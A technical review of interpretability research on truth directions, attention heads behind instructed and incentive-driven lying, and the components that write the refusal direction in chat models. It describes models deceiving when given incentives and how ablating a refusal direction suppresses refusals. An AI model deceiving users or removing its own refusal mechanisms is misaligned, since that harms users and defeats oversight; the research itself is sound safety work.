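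Later work has found truthful heads by other methods but has not closed this gap. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) ranks the heads of Vicuna-7B with probes and examines them in LLaVA-1.5, a model built on Vicuna that also takes images. For a question such as "Who is wearing the dress?", the top three heads attended to the relevant part of the image, while the attention of the bottom three depended mostly on position. Heads that retrieve evidence would be expected to show this pattern, but retrieving evidence is different from evaluating it, and a visual comparison of six heads is only suggestive. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes NoVo, a method that selects a small set of heads by the length of their output vectors, without a probe. The paper then examines the MLP layers, which Li and colleagues left out of their head-by-head search.

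### Where truth information sits in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark began with the whole residual stream. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied the residual stream from the true run into the false one, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

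Three places in the residual stream mattered. The first was the city name, where the stream probably just encodes which city it is. The second was the end of the prompt, where the stream already encodes the answer, since applying the unembedding there gives tokens like "true". The third was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, up to about layer 15. Marks and Tegmark think the model stores whether the statement is true there, much as Pythia stores sentiment at commas. The 7B model showed the same pattern, and the 70B model showed it for cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

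Marks and Tegmark took their directions from the full stop at layer 15 and tested them by adding them to the residual stream, or subtracting them from it, at this third place. Their scale runs from 0 (no change in the answer) to 1 (the model treats a false statement as confidently as a true one, or the reverse). The difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations, tested on Spanish vocabulary, scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52. A difference in means between likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements in it, still scored 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark leave unexplained. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the vocabulary statements, so part of the effect may come from how plausible the text is.

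Their trace only narrows the computation down to positions and layers. By layer 15 of the 13B model, the residual stream at the full stop is the sum of about 600 head and MLP outputs, and patching replaces the whole sum. Palit and colleagues' truthfulness graphs for Gemma-2-2B include single features, but one of the leading features was for place names.

### Attention and MLP layers at the full stop

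*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) splits the stream one step further, into attention layers and MLP layers, in 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. It uses 250 pairs of sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the word that makes one of them false. The truth direction at each layer is the main direction of the differences within pairs, measured at the full stop. It is scored by AUC, the probability that a random true statement lies further along the direction than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

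At the layer where truth was easiest to read, the attention output alone separated true from false statements better than the MLP output did in all 14 models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the AUC was 0.845 for attention and 0.734 for the MLP. This is weaker evidence than it seems that attention computes truth, because true and false statements end in the same full stop. As at the final "is" of the film reviews, only attention can bring a difference to that token, even if an MLP layer computed it at an earlier word.

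The results for later layers are more informative, partly because Vicidomini corrected an early mistake. At first, the MLP seemed to write along the truth direction at the best layer and against it one layer later, with average gaps between true and false statements of +0.73 and −0.69 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Vicidomini fitted the direction at other layers, the change of sign moved with it. The direction had been fitted to the residual stream after the MLP wrote to it, so it already leaned towards that MLP's output. With a direction fitted just before the MLP, the MLP's contribution was usually negative in that layer too.

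The same problem can affect any direct attribution in which a component helped define the direction used to measure it. It also affects Vicidomini's attention scores, because the residual stream just before a layer's MLP already includes that layer's attention output. The cleanest comparison uses layers after the one where the direction was fitted. In those layers, attention mostly wrote along the direction and the MLPs mostly wrote against it. The two Granite models, whose MLP layers send each token to a few of many sub-networks, fitted this pattern less well.

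Ablation supports the split. Vicidomini set the MLP outputs to zero for three layers after the best one, and the AUC at the end of those layers rose in all nine models tested, by 0.05 to 0.21. In Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 0.740 to 0.847, while zeroing the attention outputs instead lowered it to 0.593. Removing only the part of an MLP layer's output along the truth direction raised the AUC by just 0.014 per layer on average, and removing a random direction had no effect. Most of the loss of readability must therefore come from something other than MLP layers writing against the direction. The work is by one independent researcher and analyzes only whole layers, so it doesn't identify specific heads or neurons.

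### A one-layer model that learns a truth direction

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a small transformer to study why a model would learn a truth direction. They started from the observation that false statements tend to appear together. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of the reported events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were distributed randomly. A model can therefore use one false claim as evidence that others in the same text are more likely.

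The training data reduce this to four tokens: a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, another subject $x'$ and its attribute $y'$, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject has one right attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ both attributes in a sequence are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and use the result to predict $y'$. When there are many possible attributes, this saves

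$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per sequence. That is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits at $\rho=0.8$ and only 0.08 bits at $\rho=0.99$.

The model has one attention head, no MLP layer and a normalisation step before the output. In the simplest version, the head attends equally to all tokens so far and only its OV matrix $W$ is trained. Let $e_z$ be the embedding of token $z$ and $u_z$ the direction that raises the logit of $z$, all perpendicular to one another. With the coefficients set equal for simplicity, and apart from terms for position, training leads to

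$$We_x=-\alpha e_x+\beta u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta u_y$$

where $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. From a subject, the head writes a prediction of the right attribute and subtracts the subject's own embedding. From an attribute, it writes the embedding of the matching subject and lowers the attribute's own logit.

If $y$ is the right attribute of $x$, the two outputs cancel exactly. If it isn't, four perpendicular terms remain:

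$$W(e_x+e_y)=-\alpha e_x+\alpha e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta u_{g(x)}-\beta u_y$$

Take $\alpha=\beta=1$. At the position of $y$, the stream contains the embedding of $y$ and a vector for the position, whose sum has length $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The head adds half of the sum above, which is zero for a true pair and lengthens the stream to $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ for a false one. Normalisation divides by the stream's length, so the component along the position vector becomes 0.71 for a true pair and 0.58 for a false one. A probe along the position vector with a threshold of 0.64 then separates all true pairs from all false ones.

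Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe can separate true and false pairs at this position without the normalisation step. The shorter stream also enlarges the logits after division, so the model predicts $g(x')$ confidently after a true pair. After a false pair, the logit of $g(x')$ ties with that of $g(x)$, and the prediction is less confident.

Direct attribution would fail on this model. Only the head checks the fact, but it writes nothing along the position vector, so its contribution to the truth direction is zero. Before normalisation, true and false pairs have the same average stream, so their difference in means is also zero. This is an extreme case of the problem that a component can change a projection just by lengthening the vector.

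### Learning the facts first, then truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all parts of a one-layer model, including the embeddings and attention weights, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with $\rho=0.99$. The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches it memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute even in false sequences. After about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million sequences, a probe abruptly began to detect whether a sequence was true. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. As in the simpler version, probes failed before normalisation and succeeded after it.

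The order makes sense, since a model can't distinguish true sequences from false ones before it has learned the relevant facts. The delay grew as false sequences became rarer. A truth direction still appeared at $\rho=0.999$ but not when every sequence was true.

In four out of five training runs with three layers, the model learned a different solution. It computed whether the pair was true at the first attribute's token, and a head in a later layer copied the result to the next subject. A probe would rank that head as truthful, though it only copies the result.

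### Checks in larger models

The evidence from larger models is stronger for why models learn a truth direction than for how they compute it. Small transformers with MLP layers, trained on CounterFact sentences grouped by truth, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a fact, rather than two true ones, cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of 4.55. Adding a truth vector at layer 11 raised the probability again, even after false sentences. Both Llama results are consistent with the model tracking whether its context is reliable, but they don't show how the truth direction gets into the residual stream.

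To see when a truth direction forms, Ravfogel and colleagues also tested versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. They put a fact after true or false context and probed for whether the context was true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
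| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The last column is the difference in entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's prediction is. All three numbers rise together, with no separate second phase, although the model's uncertainty after false context keeps growing when its recall has nearly levelled off. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a real model keeps encountering new facts, which would blur the phases. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in this model, where the truth signal built up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possibility among several, but researchers can still look for its cancelling outputs in larger models.

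### More than one truth direction

Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" often fail on statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this with two directions: a general truth direction, and one whose sign flips when the statement is negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction became dominant. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a transition in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions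 for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early direction may represent something like close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". If so, the components a trace finds depend on the statements used. Suppose one component writes $(0,1)$ when the city and country match and $(0,-1)$ when they don't, and another writes $(0.5,0)$ for a true statement and $(-0.5,0)$ for a false one. On statements without "not", the difference in means is $(1,2)$, and the matching component accounts for 80% of its length. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but the names don't match, so the matching component writes $(0,-1)$. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, this component's contributions cancel, and the difference in means becomes $(1,0)$, which comes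 entirely from the other component. A trace that uses only affirmative statements could therefore identify the wrong components and still appear to score very well.

The direction also varies with the prompt and the task. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probe directions became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Directions for arithmetic formed in later layers than directions for simple facts. A probe trained to check how many of two cities lie in a country scored an AUC of 0.57 when tested with five cities, while a probe trained with five cities reached 0.82.

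Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for several truth directions at the same layer in *From Directions to Cones*. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements. They then used gradient descent to search for up to five perpendicular vectors that turn "No" into "Yes" when added, turn "Yes" into "No" when removed, and barely affect unrelated tasks. All combinations of these vectors with non-negative weights form a cone. The table gives the average share of answers flipped by directions sampled from each cone.

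| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The larger models have many directions that control the answer, while the smaller ones have fewer. Yu and colleagues interpret the additional vectors as further parts of how the models represent truth, but their comparison with the difference in means gives a reason for doubt. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, and all the other vectors had a similarity of zero to about eight decimal places. Random vectors of that dimension would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so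 the search procedure almost certainly forced the other vectors to be perpendicular to the difference in means.

True and false statements have the same average projection onto any vector perpendicular to their difference in means, so direct attribution has no difference between the averages to divide among the components. Removing such a vector may still flip the model's answer, but this is evidence about the components that read from the vector, not those that write to it.

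## Lying on instruction

Some chat models answer nearly every easy true-or-false question wrongly when a prompt tells them to lie. Guessing would get about half of the answers right, so a model that gets almost none right must be using its knowledge of the facts to choose wrong answers. An honest run and a lying run on the same statement draw on the same knowledge but give opposite answers. Several studies compare the two runs to find the attention heads responsible for the difference.

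### Restoring honest answers in Llama 2

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) studied LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. They kept only statements that the smaller 7B version had judged correctly and confidently, so that ignorance would rarely explain a wrong answer. Without a fixed opening for the reply, the model instructed to lie leaned towards "False" whatever the statement. They therefore started each reply with words such as "The statement is definitely" and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

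They first trained a probe on each head's output under the honest prompt and tested it under the lying prompt. Many probes from the early and middle layers still reached about 90% accuracy. Many from after about layer 23 fell to as low as 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy still detects whether the statement is true, but with the sign reversed.

Next, they copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. To find which of the 320 heads in those layers mattered, they patched all but one, checked whether accuracy on 50 scientific facts fell, and repeated this for every head. Only 46 heads, or 0.9% of all heads in the model, lowered accuracy when left out.

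Patching those 46 heads alone gave 83% correct answers on the full set of scientific facts, compared with 64% for patching all 320, so some of the other heads apparently worked against the honest answer. The search used only 50 statements, so a head could qualify by changing a single answer. It would also miss redundant heads.

The table shows how the 46 heads did on other topics. For the last column, Campbell and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, from the lying run into the honest one.

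| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads from honest run | Honest prompt, 46 heads from lying run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

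The 46 heads are largely sufficient to switch the answer in both directions, though less so for inventions and elements. Attention layers before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the logits of "True" and "False", and layers 45 to 75 contributed most. The heads must therefore affect the answer through later components, which the study did not trace.

Much of their effect also comes from tokens before the last one. On the scientific facts, patching only the last token gave 8.8% correct answers, patching the last 10 gave 35.2%, and patching the last 15 gave 70.4%. The fixed opening of the reply is about a dozen tokens long, so the jump between 10 and 15 comes roughly where the patch reaches the start of the reply.

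### Removing heads from Llama 3.1

Patching from an honest run shows what is sufficient to restore the truth. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) instead tested which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lying depends on. They gave the model prompts such as "Tell a lie" followed by a question about the capital of Australia, and set the outputs of selected parts to zero.

The chat format places tokens between the question and the reply only to mark where one turn ends and the next begins. Zeroing the MLP layers at these tokens, anywhere from about layer 1 to layer 15, made the model worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. Blocking attention from these tokens to the subject of the question ("Australia") had the largest effect around layer 10, and blocking their attention to words such as "lie" had the largest effect around layers 11 and 12. The result then moved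 to the last token around layer 13. The same interventions had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth. This suggests that the model combines the instruction with the question at these tokens.

Huan and colleagues then zeroed the heads in layers 13 and 15 one at a time. Zeroing most of them made little difference, but a few, including head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15, had large effects. To choose a set of heads from the whole model, they used a greedy search, which finds the head whose removal reduces lying the most, then the head whose removal along with the first reduces it the most, and so on. Choosing 12 of 1,024 heads this way takes about 12,000 tests, whereas there are more than $10^{27}$ possible sets of 12. Like the leave-one-out search, the greedy search can miss redundant heads.

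The researchers ran the experiment on questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time by default and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Removing 12 heads, 1.2% of the total, brought the rate of wrong answers under the lying prompt down to the default level. The researchers found a similarly sparse set of heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

It is unclear how removing 12 whole heads affects the model's other abilities. Huan and colleagues measured performance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, only for a different intervention, adding an honesty vector to the residual stream in layers 10 to 15. Accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.4% or 59.7%, depending on the vector's strength. Pushing the model towards lying lowered it to 57.1%. They also used the honesty vector, rather than removing heads, to make a simulated salesperson more honest.

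### A direction that turns around

The reversed probes in Llama 2 suggest that the truth direction changes when a model lies. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Representations in Motion*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they computed two difference-in-means directions between true and false statements, one under an honest prompt and one under a lying prompt. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, but from about layer 9 they diverged, became perpendicular, and ended up nearly opposite.

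Yang and colleagues call this a rotation, but no component has to rotate anything. Suppose the stream contains a truth part and an answer part that are perpendicular. For true statements, the truth part is positive under both prompts, while the answer part points to "True" under the honest prompt and to "False" under the lying one. If the parts have strengths $t$ and $a$, the two directions are $(t,a)$ and $(t,-a)$, with cosine similarity

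$$\frac{t^2-a^2}{t^2+a^2}$$

This equals 1 before the answer forms ($a=0$), 0 when the parts are equally strong, and −0.8 when $a=3t$. The similarity can therefore fall from 1 almost to −1 while the truth part stays the same and only the answer part grows. Yang and colleagues also kept only the trials in which the model followed the instruction, so every lying answer was the opposite of the honest one. Any layer that represents the upcoming answer strongly enough would show a reversal.

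Either way, the reversal makes it hard to attribute the direction to components using one fixed vector. In the example with $t=1$ and $a=3$, suppose one head writes the truth part and another writes the answer part. In the lying run, the answer head contributes −2.85 to the gap between true and false statements along the unit direction from the honest run, +2.85 along the one from the lying run, and zero along the early direction, $(1,0)$. With the same output, this head appears to oppose the concept, to write most of it, or to be irrelevant. The truth head contributes 0.32, 0.32 and 1 along these three directions. A study of lying therefore has to report which prompt and which layer supplied the direction. Ideally it would also separate the truth part from the answer part, for example by using some statements on which the model fails to follow the instruction.

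Yang and colleagues summarised each rotation by the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. Because this measure picks the most extreme pair of layers, even random directions give a positive drop. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation after shuffling the true and false labels.

| Task | Prompt variants | Average drop (maximum 2) | p-value |
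|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | < 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Left or right from another person's viewpoint | 20 | 1.402 | < 0.0001 |
| Wrong answers from lack of knowledge | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The result for lying is solid. The result for agreeing with the user can't be distinguished from the result with shuffled labels, although the paper's main text presents it as another case of rotation. The fourth task was meant as a control without rotation, yet its drop in cosine similarity is significant. Yang and colleagues consider cosine similarity less meaningful there because the activations form curves rather than a line.

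Yang and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible by replacing heads' outputs in the honest run, one head at a time, with their average outputs from lying runs. The few heads with a large effect on the answer were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Huan and colleagues had found heads with strong effects in the same part of the same model by removing heads from the lying run, so two different interventions give the same location. When Yang and colleagues patched up to 30 of the top heads at once, the change in the answer and the rotation grew together, while patching random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the two have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

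### Instruction-following or deception

All these experiments contrast two instructions, so the heads they find could carry the decision to deceive someone, the instruction itself, a rule such as "answer the opposite", the truth of the statement, or the finished answer. Philosophers usually don't count a wrong answer alone as a lie. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a liar typically asserts something to someone without believing it. A user who asks for a lie about Australia's capital and gets one is hardly deceived.

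Campbell et al. and Huan et al. chose questions that the models could answer, so ignorance does not explain the wrong answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes this requirement explicit by defining a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant with no incentive to lie. This definition ensures that the model had the right answer available, but a model that obeys a request for wrong answers also meets it.

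There is some evidence that the heads carry the instruction more than the finished answer. If Yang and colleagues averaged over true and false statements, they inserted the same outputs for both, so those outputs could make the model reverse its answer but couldn't specify which answer to give. The patches in Llama 2 don't show whether the heads carry the instruction or the answer, because they came from an honest run on the same statement and may have included the answer.

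Yang and colleagues defined one direction as the difference between honest runs and successful lies, then projected failed lies onto it. In a failed lie, the model is prompted to lie but tells the truth. The failed lies fell near the successful ones, so this direction tracks the instruction in the prompt rather than what the model ends up doing. On a second direction, from failed to successful lies, the failed lies fell close to the honest runs. The two directions separate the instruction to lie from its execution, but nobody has repeated this test for individual heads.

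Lying is harder to separate from reversing an answer. In one prompt, Campbell and colleagues told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies. This would have been the right control, but the model largely ignored the instruction. It still answered correctly 68% of the time on average across the six topics, compared with 86% with the honest prompt, so there was little reversal for the heads to undo.

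Three of their other prompts are more useful because they differ only in whether they told the model to answer in a "lying", "deceptive" or "inaccurate" manner. All three produced mostly wrong answers. Patching the 46 heads restored an average of 70% correct answers for "lying" and 76% for "deceptive", but only 40% for "inaccurate". The heads seem to depend on more than a request for wrong answers. But they may only respond to words about dishonesty, since Campbell and colleagues selected them with a prompt that described the model as "lying" and "deceitful".

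In Yang and colleagues' viewpoint task, however, the model reversed left and right to describe a table from the opposite seat, and the left-right direction rotated almost as much as the truth direction did under a lying prompt. Nobody is deceived in that task, so rotation can't be a sign of deception. Yang and colleagues did not report whether the heads in layers 13 to 15 also drive the reversal in this task. That result would have tested whether those heads reverse answers in general.

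The lying prompt in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* by Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) tells the model both to be deceptive and to assess the statement incorrectly. The activity of sparse features in Llama-3.1-8B shifted sharply around layers 10 to 15, close to where the heads are, but either instruction could have caused the shift.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) separated false content from disobedience. They paired true and false statements with a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled the true statements as lies because those violate the instruction. A probe that tracks only truth should score close to 0 on these reversed labels, and one that tracks only compliance should score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55 in Llama-3.3-70B, so they tracked neither truth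 nor compliance consistently. A probe trained on the reversed labels scored 0.28 on ordinary facts, which suggests that it relied partly on whether the content was true. The same design would work for ranking heads, but Ying and colleagues studied only probes.

Heads found with lying prompts may also carry information about truth. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked heads by how much their outputs changed between lying and honest instructions, then by how much they changed between a user's wrong and correct opinions. The second comparison involves no instruction to lie. In Qwen3-8B, the two rankings shared 25 of their top 34 heads, which suggests that many of these heads respond to whether a claim is wrong. The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is weaker because the rankings shared only 6 of their top 15 heads. That is about 5.5 times as many as expected by chance, but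 unrelated sentiment and topic tasks gave 4 to 7 times chance. Pandey uses "lying" for a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions and makes no claim about intent.

### Deception without an instruction

A better test is whether the same heads matter when the model isn't told to lie. Yang and colleagues gave models roles with incentives, such as a legal assistant rewarded for selling an expensive service. The directions rotated here too, as they would whenever the answer contradicts the facts. A classifier trained on activation paths under lying instructions identified the kind of behaviour in these scenarios with 68% accuracy, and one trained on the scenarios reached 76% on the instructed cases (chance is 33%). Some of the pattern carries over, but they did not patch any heads in these scenarios, so they did not test whether the same heads matter.

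The similarity between the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception depends on which tokens are used to compute them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Averaged over the tokens of the reply, they had cosine similarities of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions. At the last token of the prompt, they were nearly perpendicular, at 0.05 and 0.01. The head studies intervene mostly at or near the start of the reply, where the two kinds of deception appear to have least in common. Low similarity doesn't mean that the mechanisms are unrelated, though, because adding a direction from one setting during generation changed how often the model deceived in the other, and the directions from the last prompt token worked best.

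Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, came closest to locating a decision to deceive. They put four reasoning models in situations where deception would help them, such as a card game with bluffing or the sale of a faulty car, and never told them to deceive. By sampling many continuations from each sentence of the reasoning, they found sentences after which deception became much more likely. They then compared a deceptive sentence with an honest one that followed the same text, so the instruction was identical in both runs.

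Patching 0.8% to 8.3% of the heads from the honest sentence lowered the probability of the deceptive one by 46% to 75% in the card game. Patching the same heads lowered it by 31% to 77% in the other four situations, while patching random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%. This method removes the confound with instructions but introduces another, because the two sentences contain different words. A patched head may make the deceptive sentence less likely just by carrying information about a different one. The probability of a sentence also doesn't measure how often a model deceives. In a test of one model's behaviour, adding an honesty vector at the selected heads lowered the rate of deception only from 63% to 52%. The labels are imperfect too, since any move off the shortest route in a maze game counted as deceptive, even if it was a mistake.

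None of these studies patched heads found with lying instructions into runs where the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to lie. Until someone does, the 46 heads in Llama 2 and the heads in layers 13 to 15 of Llama 3.1 are best described as helping the model follow an instruction to answer falsely.

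## The attention heads and layers that write the refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. Refusal is convenient to trace because researchers can pair a harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words, and the start of the reply usually shows whether the model is refusing. In 2023, researchers began searching for the attention heads involved in refusal. When that search stalled, it led to the idea of a refusal direction, and researchers have only recently returned to the question of which components write it.

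### Six heads that could cause refusal

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests for Llama-2-7B-chat from one template, "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object such as a gun or a pie. They scored refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" and patched activations from harmful runs into harmless ones. Patching unexpectedly had a strong effect between about layers 5 and 15 at a token that only helps to mark the end of the user's request. When they inserted the harmful run's residual stream there at layer 9, the model declined on ethical grounds to explain how to make a pie. It still wrote about pies, so the inserted vector seems to have encoded that the request was harmful, but not what the request was.

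Attention heads in layers 5 to 10 produced most of this effect, and six of them scored above the researchers' threshold. When the researchers patched only these six, the model still offered to help with the pie but warned against harmful or illegal ingredients. It refused outright only after they doubled the six outputs.

Removing the heads had even less effect. Arditi replaced the heads' outputs on harmful prompts with their outputs on harmless ones, and in a second test ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly in both tests. Arditi described the heads as sufficient but not necessary to induce refusal, and inferred that other pathways also trigger it. Redundant components would produce these results.

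The outputs of the six heads differed between harmful and harmless prompts along similar directions, so the researchers averaged the differences into a single vector. Adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse harmless requests. Subtracting it could prevent a refusal, which removing the heads had not done. This difference makes sense if several components write along the same direction, because subtracting the vector counteracts all of them at once.

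### From a circuit to a direction

The group kept looking for a refusal circuit with activation patching, path patching and attribution patching, but found only a rough outline that gave them little insight. They then switched from looking for the components that matter to looking for the feature the model represents. Neel Nanda, who supervised the later work, has called the single refusal direction a fallback idea that grew out of Arditi's partial results. In hindsight, the researchers suspected that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuitry, so a behaviour that comes only from fine-tuning may have no separate circuit.

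In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every chat-format token after the instruction. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction from the whole residual stream made refusals much rarer in all 13 models. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests; for example, one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction changed MMLU scores by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family, so general knowledge seems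 to depend little on it.

Arditi and colleagues call the refusal direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but this doesn't identify which components write it. Removing a direction from the residual stream cancels what every component writes along it, so the result would be the same whether one head or a thousand components had written it. The name "refusal direction" is also partly a convenience, since the vector comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger.

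"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" analyzes the writers only in its smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. It projects the output of each attention head and MLP layer at the last token onto the refusal direction and examines the eight heads that write the most on harmful requests. All eight are in layers 10 to 14, four of them in layer 14, and they attend mostly to the instruction. On versions of the same requests that the model did not refuse, they attended less to the instruction and wrote much less along the direction. This makes them good candidates for the main writers. But the paper doesn't give their share of the total projection or test whether refusal depends on them, so many other components could contribute as well.

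### Layer by layer in four models

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied the components that write the refusal direction in four newer models. They used the difference-in-means direction from the layer where removing it reduced refusal the most, which was near the middle of each model. The embedding and all the attention and MLP layers before that layer make up 27 to 39 components, depending on the model. The researchers blocked subsets of these components from writing along the direction and counted how many harmful requests the model then answered. To find a small subset with nearly the full effect, they repeatedly dropped the least important component.

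| Model | Upstream components | Attention layers in the set | MLP layers in the set | Share of upstream | Effect of the set, relative to full removal | Effect of all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |

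Among the layers in the set, attention layers had the largest individual contrastive direct attributions in all four models. The MLP layers' contributions were smaller and spread over many layers. In Qwen and Mistral, one attention layer 7 to 10 layers before the point of measurement contributed more than many closer ones. In Qwen, MLP layers 12 and 14 wrote against the refusal direction.

Surprisingly, the four sets contain 32 MLP layers and only 13 attention layers, perhaps because the search and the attribution measure different things. Siu and colleagues found that most MLP layers in the sets write along the direction by similar amounts on harmful and harmless requests, whereas attention layers write much more on harmful ones. Writes that are similar on both kinds of request cancel out in the contrastive attribution, but they still add to the projection on harmful requests, and refusal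 presumably depends on the total projection.

The same reasoning could explain the two opposing layers in Qwen. Suppose an MLP layer writes 0.5 along the direction on harmful requests and 0.9 on harmless ones. Its contribution to the difference is −0.4, so it appears to oppose refusal, but it still adds 0.5 on a harmful request. The search kept both layers, and leaving either out would have weakened the intervention by about 10 points, which is hard to explain if they simply opposed refusal.

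### How concentrated the writing is

Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal "is not diffusely encoded across a transformer". Their results support a weaker claim, that intervening on a third to a half of the layers is enough to affect refusal almost fully. Each such set of layers accounts for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and many small writes from the other layers supply the rest. If every upstream layer wrote the same amount, the sets would account for 28% to 48%, so the average layer in a set writes at most about 2.2 times as much as the average upstream layer.

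A set of heads and layers that writes half of the refusal direction can have nearly the full effect on behaviour for at least two reasons. Refusal may stop well before the projection onto the direction reaches zero. Layers outside the set may also write less along the direction when the layers they read from change. In either case, the effect on behaviour is an overestimate of how much of the direction the set writes.

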